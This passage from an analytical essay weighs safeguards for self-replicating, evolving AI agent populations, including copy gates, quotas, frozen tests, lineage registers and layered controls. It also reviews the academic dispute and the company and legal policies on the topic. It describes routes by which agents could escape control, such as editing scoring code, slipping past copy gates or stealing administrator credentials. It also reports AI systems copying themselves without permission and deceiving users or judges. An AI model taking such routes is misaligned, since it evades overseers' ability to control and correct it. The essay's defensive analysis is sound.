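| Agents copy at their own rates | 14% | 86% |

B shrinks more slowly if the only change is that agents gain the copy trigger, and keeps its share if the only change is that the outer loop drops the ranking. With both changes, B takes over. These results depend on how strong the ranking is. If B made 1.5 copies for each of A's, giving agents the copy trigger would be enough for B's share to grow, even with squared scores.

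Random removal can also be safe if the outer loop uses scores when it picks parents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A shared pool is a problem only if extra resources help an agent reproduce, either by letting it make more copies or by raising its score. If the outer loop ranks agents by the share of tasks they solve, an agent that takes extra computing time gains no offspring from it.

Letting agents edit the scoring code, the removal rule or the copying gate can be enough on its own to turn artificial selection into natural selection. A leak in the gate can also be enough if each copy that bypasses it leaves more than one successor on average.

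### The dispute over how to classify today's systems

In 2026, *PNAS* published Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper on evolvable AI, a commentary by Boudry and a reply. Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution differs from breeding and is dangerous. They disagree about which one describes current AI and how soon that could change.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that some current techniques are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. They gave the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example because it improves its own coding ability as well as its scores. Boudry answers that people set the benchmarks and that none of the system's agents reproduces autonomously. He is right about the current system, but "edging closer" describes a trend, and the follow-up work on hyperagents gives that claim some support. One experiment let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, although the outer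 loop still made every copy and the researchers still set the test.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder case. Müller and colleagues argue that these models are easy to copy and that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions succeed, so the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without central control and often unintentionally.

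Whether people are breeding a version depends on why they copy it, not on how many of them do. If they copy it because it does what they want, they are breeding it. If it spreads because it is easy to copy or persuades people to share it, selection is natural. Those traits help a version spread among almost any group of users, so Boudry's point that breeders have varied tastes is no reassurance about them. Researchers could use the Price equation to measure both effects if they recorded how many copies each version left, what users wanted from it and how persuasive it was. Neither side offers such figures, so open-weight models could be evolving in both ways at once.

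### How near uncontrolled evolution is

In their reply, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. They say that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

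Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. He argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. However, he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and thinks self-replicating agents will probably get loose one day.

Müller and colleagues also drew a comparison with COVID-19 when they asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that experts already knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. The comparison doesn't help much in judging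 how close the danger is, because software can change far more in one generation than a virus can.

The strongest evidence for urgency is that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and without permission. But copying isn't enough for evolution, which also needs heritable differences between the copies. Hintze points out that a model that copies its weights exactly can't evolve, and considers other ways for models to reproduce, including these:

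- Small models can evolve if each one writes out the program that trains its offspring. Five of nine leading models wrote a program of this kind whose offspring reproduced in turn, as did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models, but none of 18 models that Hintze ran locally.
- A larger model can teach its offspring with text that it generates. Even with one of the smallest pre-trained language models, this took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the offspring learned only part of what its parent knew.
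- A model could copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy on text that it inherits and varies. This would need only one round of fine-tuning per copy, but Hintze didn't test it.

Hintze concludes that large models can't yet feasibly reproduce by teaching their offspring, and that the computing needed to store and run them would make secret copies easy to detect. This is reassuring about weights but much less so about agents, because an agent could copy its weights exactly and still pass on altered prompts, notes and tools, which take almost no effort to change. If an agent can already copy itself and pay for computing, evolution could therefore be closer than we would expect from the training costs Hintze describes. But it would still take many rounds of copying outside human control, and neither Boudry nor Müller and colleagues report a population of agents that has done this.

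### Rana and Singh's proposed thresholds

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They would assess at least five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances autonomously;
- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist from one agent to the next;
- whether they can vary, for instance through rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
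- whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion favour some versions over others;
- whether the system can act on the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

They cite Continual Harness to show why this is urgent. Its agent revises its own prompt, helpers, skills and memory during one continuous run, and can also update its underlying model.

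These properties show whether a system could evolve, but not who would control its evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine has all five except autonomous copying, and TerraLingua has all five except access to the outside world. A reviewer who only counted properties would score both systems four out of five, although the first works more like a breeding programme and the second more like an ecosystem. The assessment would be more useful if it also recorded who controls each property.

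Rana and Singh would allow the release of a system only if it met explicit conditions:

- it can't acquire cloud computing autonomously;
- it can't deploy itself without supervision;
- every variant carries a digital signature, and its developer can revoke it;
- it runs in a sandbox;
- an independent log records its high-risk tool calls;
- it passes shutdown tests, set in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

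Rana and Singh call these rules thresholds but give no numbers for them. They don't say how many failed shutdown tests should block a release, or how much variation makes a system evolvable. Neither they nor Boudry nor Müller and colleagues estimate how many successors an escaped agent would leave, or how reliably its copies would inherit an ability to evade control. Those two quantities would determine whether escaped agents die out or multiply.

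Researchers could start with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish its full logs, including every agent's ancestry, which would let others calculate how much of its improvement came from selection and how much from the edits. For agents already in use, someone would first have to keep the lineage records that Rana and Singh ask for.

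## What each safeguard costs and which to keep first

A team that knows where its agents could gain control of reproduction still has to decide how much to give up to prevent this. A safeguard can lower performance, use computing power or staff time, or reduce novelty, meaning that fewer new kinds of agent appear. The table gives rough expectations of these effects for the 100 coding agents.

| Safeguard | Lost performance | Computing | Staff time | Lost novelty |
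|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop starts every copy and caps the population | None expected | Almost none | Little, if an outer loop exists | Little, unless reproduction is the subject |
| Quotas for computing time | Slight | Some hours go unused | Building a meter | Little, unless competition is the subject |
| Ranking by score | None, if the test is good | 5,500 to 10,000 task runs a round | Writing and renewing the test | Some, if a few winners fill the population |
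| Freezing the test, copying routine and outer loop | None measured so far | None | Setting permissions, fixing faults by hand | Little |
| Freezing all heritable code | Everything beyond the best starting agent | None | None | All |

### Safeguards that cost little

An outside copy trigger takes little extra work to add because most systems that breed agents already have an outer loop. A team without one would have to build it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagent experiments and AIDE², the outer loop made every copy, and the agents still improved a great deal. None of these experiments included a version in which agents copied themselves, so we can't tell whether the safeguard slowed their improvement.

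The main drawback of quotas is idle time. Suppose 50 coding agents need 40 minutes each per round and another 50 could use 80. A shared pool of 100 hours would be exactly enough for all of them. With a quota of one hour each, the first 50 leave 20 minutes unused, or about 17 hours in total, a sixth of the pool. The outer loop can use those hours for extra tests instead of returning them to the agents. Fixed budgets didn't stop the research agents in AIDE² from improving. But quotas would defeat the purpose of a study like Tierra, where the researcher wants to observe competition for memory and processor time.

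What a team loses by freezing code depends on which code it freezes. Freezing all heritable code in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have eliminated its entire 30-point gain on SWE-bench. But hyperagents that could rewrite the rule for choosing parents did no better than those using the researchers' rule, so freezing that part of the outer loop didn't measurably reduce performance. Freezing a test does create some work for staff, who must repair its faults themselves.

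Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. At that rate, monitoring the $22,000 Darwin Gödel Machine run would add around $4,400. The overhead may be higher or lower for a small experiment, since OpenAI monitors much larger systems for many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Staged tests and what they miss

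Ranking costs as much as the tests behind it. If each of the 100 agents attempts 100 tasks, the outer loop has to run 10,000 tasks a round. It can save money by giving every agent 10 tasks first and then giving 90 more to the better half:

100 × 10 + 50 × 90 = 5,500.

At an invented price of 50 cents a task, this lowers the cost of a round from $5,000 to $2,750.

The saving comes at the expense of agents that are unlucky early on. With 50 A agents, which solve 60% of tasks, and 50 B agents, which solve 50%, about 31 A agents and 19 B agents will pass the first stage. A full test would put about 42 A agents and 8 B agents in the better half. This does little harm when A is common, because plenty of A agents remain to become parents. A new type that exists as a single agent is at much greater risk. Suppose one agent acquires a change that lets it solve 70% of tasks:

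| Testing scheme | Task runs a round | Chance that the new agent misses the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks for every agent, better half kept | 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| 10 tasks for all, then 90 for the best 75 | 7,750 | 4% |
| 20 tasks for all, then 80 for the better half | 6,000 | 8% |
| 10 tasks for all, then 90 for the better half | 5,500 | 15% |

Doubling the first stage to 20 tasks adds only 500 runs and nearly halves the risk, so it is usually worth paying for.

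Staging also distorts the scores. The A agents that pass the first stage solve about 70% of its tasks on average, because the cut favours lucky agents. The outer loop should therefore compare the survivors on the 90 new tasks alone. The rejected agents have scores from only 10 tasks, which makes the Price equation's selection term less precise. If the same 10 tasks always come first, an agent can gain by learning those and neglecting the rest. Drawing the first tasks at random removes that advantage, and giving a few rejected agents the full test shows how often the first stage rejects agents it should have kept.

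The calculation assumes that a program can score the work. If the team wanted agents that write clear documentation, people might have to read it, and at ten minutes for each of 100 agents, that would take about 17 hours a round. Reading only the ten that score best on some automatic measure would take 100 minutes, but this would help only if the measure tracked clarity. Agents can also gain by misleading human judges, so a team without a good measure may spend many hours on a ranking that selects the wrong trait.

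### The case for letting agents control reproduction

Some researchers study open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms instead of settling on one. An outer loop that makes every copy can remove what they want to observe. As *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes, replication or reproduction is sometimes the focus of an experiment, and researchers then start from hand-written programs that copy themselves, as in Tierra.

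*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* argues that when researchers evolve neural networks in the usual way, each network's reproductive success depends on its performance, but an outside algorithm copies the genotype and adds mutations by rules the researchers wrote. Such an experiment can show which networks succeed under those rules, but not how copying or the supply of mutations would itself have evolved.

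Simulated replicators whose copying programs can evolve show an example of what a fixed routine would hide. In most earlier models, according to *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, parasites formed separate lineages that evolved alongside their hosts, and new parasites descended from hosts couldn't compete with these specialists. When the copying program could evolve, the pattern reversed, and new kinds of parasite came from replicators that had lost part of their program and could no longer copy themselves. These parasites kept other features of the replicators, so they could get past defences that distinguish a replicator's own kind from strangers. Experiments with real RNA have produced both kinds of parasite, which suggests that the models with fixed copying missed something real.

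Studying replication, parasites and variation is a good reason to let some artificial organisms control their own reproduction, but programs of a few dozen instructions are capable enough for this. Tierra's programs ran on a virtual computer with its own instruction set, so they had no easy way to act on the real computer running them. A researcher who uses only simple, isolated programs like these gives up useful products and can't assume that language-model agents would evolve in the same way.

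The compromise is much weaker for capable agents. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) reports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's advice to run evolutionary AI only in an isolated sandbox and release the results once people have tested and understood them. It also raises the possibility that a deceptive system might trick its users into releasing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI concluded from a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A coding agent with a command line is closer to those models than to an 80-instruction program.

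Simplicity doesn't guarantee safety either. Eiben and colleagues point out that evolving robots could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence, especially if many of them cooperated. A study like Tierra is safe because its programs are both simple and unable to leave their simulated world.

### Who would drop a cheap safeguard

A team in a hurry would do better to automate the copying gate than to drop it. If a person must approve each copy and takes two minutes per decision, 100 copies take 200 minutes, so a round with an hour of computing would last more than four hours. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, sets the rules in advance because agents copy too quickly for anyone to decide each case. A policy would require every copy to be on a register from the moment of its creation. It would also limit what the copy may do and how much value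 it may handle, set how long its credential lasts, and specify which copies need further approval. If a copy refers a decision upwards, its parent can't approve it. A program can enforce rules like these in a fraction of a second.

With a large population, a team might stop ranking agents to save money, since testing 100,000 agents on 100 tasks each takes 10 million runs a round. A central gate can also become a bottleneck, and if it crashes, all copying stops, so the team might let each machine copy agents locally. This still keeps the cap if each machine has a fixed number of places, for example ten machines with ten places each.

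Rivalry between laboratories can make even a careful developer reluctant to act alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It would delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, but only if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival would soon have one.

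That argument has force against a long pause or a freeze on all heritable code, because either could put a developer behind. It is a weak reason to drop an automatic copying gate, a population cap or a write-protected test, since none of these noticeably slows the developer using it. *Instrumental succession* recommends self-improving AI with humans in the loop and opposes "unnecessary guardrails" on the growth of capabilities, but a gate that leaves agents free to improve hardly counts as one. The essay's plan to move people gradually out of specific oversight roles is harder to reconcile with the gate, because someone has to decide when it no longer needs a human owner.

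### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's proposals

Müller and colleagues propose three kinds of intervention: gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and reshaping selection so that it works against deception and loss of control. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the practical measures:

- People would have to approve any action by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself.
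- Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from, and review them before use.
- Routine tests would make deception costly, so that deceptive variants spread less.

The paper also calls for licensing, staged releases, audits, stronger safeguards against abuse, ways for people to override a system, and more research on how models work internally.

A copying gate, a lineage record and a ranking that includes honesty all fit an experiment well. The ranking works only as well as the test for deception.

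Central, absolute and complete control over reproduction is harder to achieve. Müller and colleagues call for it because, they argue, imperfect control selects for agents that escape it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that an agent needn't be more intelligent than people to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. Because AI systems and people share resources, an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive.

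Müller and colleagues support early action with the precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration. In their reply to Boudry, they say that nobody should speak confidently about the timescale, because developers disclose little and progress in AI can speed up further progress. They also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks, who has worked on AI development, share an "intuition" that calls for immediate regulation. This agreement is weak evidence, since both start from similar evolutionary reasoning. The uncertainty about timing is a better argument, because a team can install a gate before its agents need one but may not be able to install it afterwards.

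The precautionary principle supports some safeguards more than others. The Rio Declaration's wording covers only "cost-effective measures", so costs still have to be compared. Without that limit, planning for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible would justify almost any measure, including a ban on experiments that could help people understand the danger. A copy trigger outside the agents' control easily passes the Rio test, but freezing all heritable code in every experiment probably doesn't.

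### Complete control or several partial controls

An experimenter who owns all the machines can come close to complete control by keeping the register and the credentials and switching everything off if necessary. Nobody has this power over open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Even great effort may not restore control after an escape. Boudry observes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

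Partial controls work better in combination. Suppose the gate misses 1% of unauthorised copies, expiring credentials fail to stop 5% of those, and a daily check of the register misses 10% of the rest. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. At 100 attempts a round, one succeeds every 200 rounds, compared with one every round with the gate alone.

Combining controls also weakens the selection for escape that worries Müller and colleagues. An agent that gets past the gate but has no working credential leaves no descendants, so it can't pass the trick on. A lineage would have to defeat all the controls at once, so selection couldn't build up that ability one step at a time. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together for the same reason. This protection fails if one trick defeats every control, as stealing an administrator's password might, so each control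 should run under a separate account. Combining controls also gives less protection against a language model that can plan several steps before trying any of them.

Rana and Singh's thresholds are partial measures of this kind. They are more useful to a regulator than a requirement for complete safeguards because an inspector can check them. But a team that controls its own machines shouldn't settle for a partial safeguard when completing it takes an afternoon.

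### What company policies and laws cover

No major policy described here bans experiments in which agents reproduce. Two of them treat self-copying less directly than one might expect.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes tracked categories, which have capability thresholds and required safeguards, from research categories, which OpenAI is still studying. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" is a research category. It means the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition excludes agents that rely on abilities already covered by a tracked category, so an agent that copied itself by hacking into other computers could fall under cybersecurity instead. The listed response to progress in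 this area is to make it a tracked category, so the framework sets no threshold at which self-copying alone would stop a project.

OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement as a category. If a model reached the critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it is in effect a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain five times its 2024 pace for several months. Researchers running an evolutionary experiment could lose control of copying long before then. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin. In November, it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

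Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has four capability thresholds, none of them for self-replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, including systems that could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed. The fourth covers automated research. For that threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. Those logs could reveal that a control on copying is failing, but the policy doesn't set a rule for who may start a copy.

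*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risk testing, treats self-replication as a separate risk area. The report defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including model weights, code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. In one of its tests, agents face the threat of termination while an automated process regularly shuts down some of the services they have deployed. The definition leaves out agents that copy only their prompts and tools and call the same hosted model, although their lineages can evolve too.

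OpenAI (2026) names two sets of requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The framework covers loss of control, which could include an agent that copies itself without permission. Rana and Singh, citing the EU AI Act among others, say many governance frameworks concentrate on intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They consider these necessary but not enough to detect an evolving population of agents.

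American politicians have proposed stricter rules that are not yet law. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until a new agency had set rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. A ban on self-improving AI might cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which people control every copy, but miss simple replicators that never improve at anything except copying.

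Any such rule is hard to define. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines, thresholds that trigger a strong response. Even supporters recognised that "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, and one participant warned that a more concrete threshold would be less connected to the actual danger. Another feared that setting red lines too early would slow beneficial work. Unregistered copying is easier to define, at least inside one organisation, because every running agent either has an entry in the register or doesn't. Under the proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*, contracts could also make a named person or company liable for whatever an unregistered copy does.

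### An order of priority

A team that can't afford every safeguard should keep them in this order:

1. **An outside copy trigger with a population cap, enforced by code that agents can't change.** It costs almost nothing where an outer loop exists, and it guards against the failure that is hardest to reverse, a growing population of agents outside the experiment.
2. **A frozen test and outer loop.** Language models can find harmful edits to either within a few rounds, and freezing them has had no measurable cost so far.
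3. **Quotas, with credentials that expire.** They waste some computing time but take away the reward for grabbing resources. Expiring credentials also help to keep any strays below one successor each.
4. **Ranking by varied, partly hidden tests.** This is the most expensive of the four to run. If the first three hold, a run without ranking mostly drifts, which wastes money but gives no advantage to agents that copy faster.
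5. **Freezing all heritable code.** This ends the experiment as a source of improvement, so it makes sense mainly for agents that are leaving the laboratory or when the other controls have failed.

Lineage records belong with the first item, since a team can't enforce a cap without knowing how many agents are running. Monitoring becomes more important as agents become more capable, and a team can offset the overhead by staging its tests. If monitoring adds 20% to each run, 5,500 staged task runs are equivalent to 6,600 unmonitored ones, about a third fewer than the 10,000 needed without staging.

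The order changes when agents launch copies of themselves, because the test then has to counteract any advantage from copying faster. Ranking moves up to second for a team that wants useful agents. For a team studying reproduction itself, ranking would spoil the result, and the closed virtual machine has to come first.
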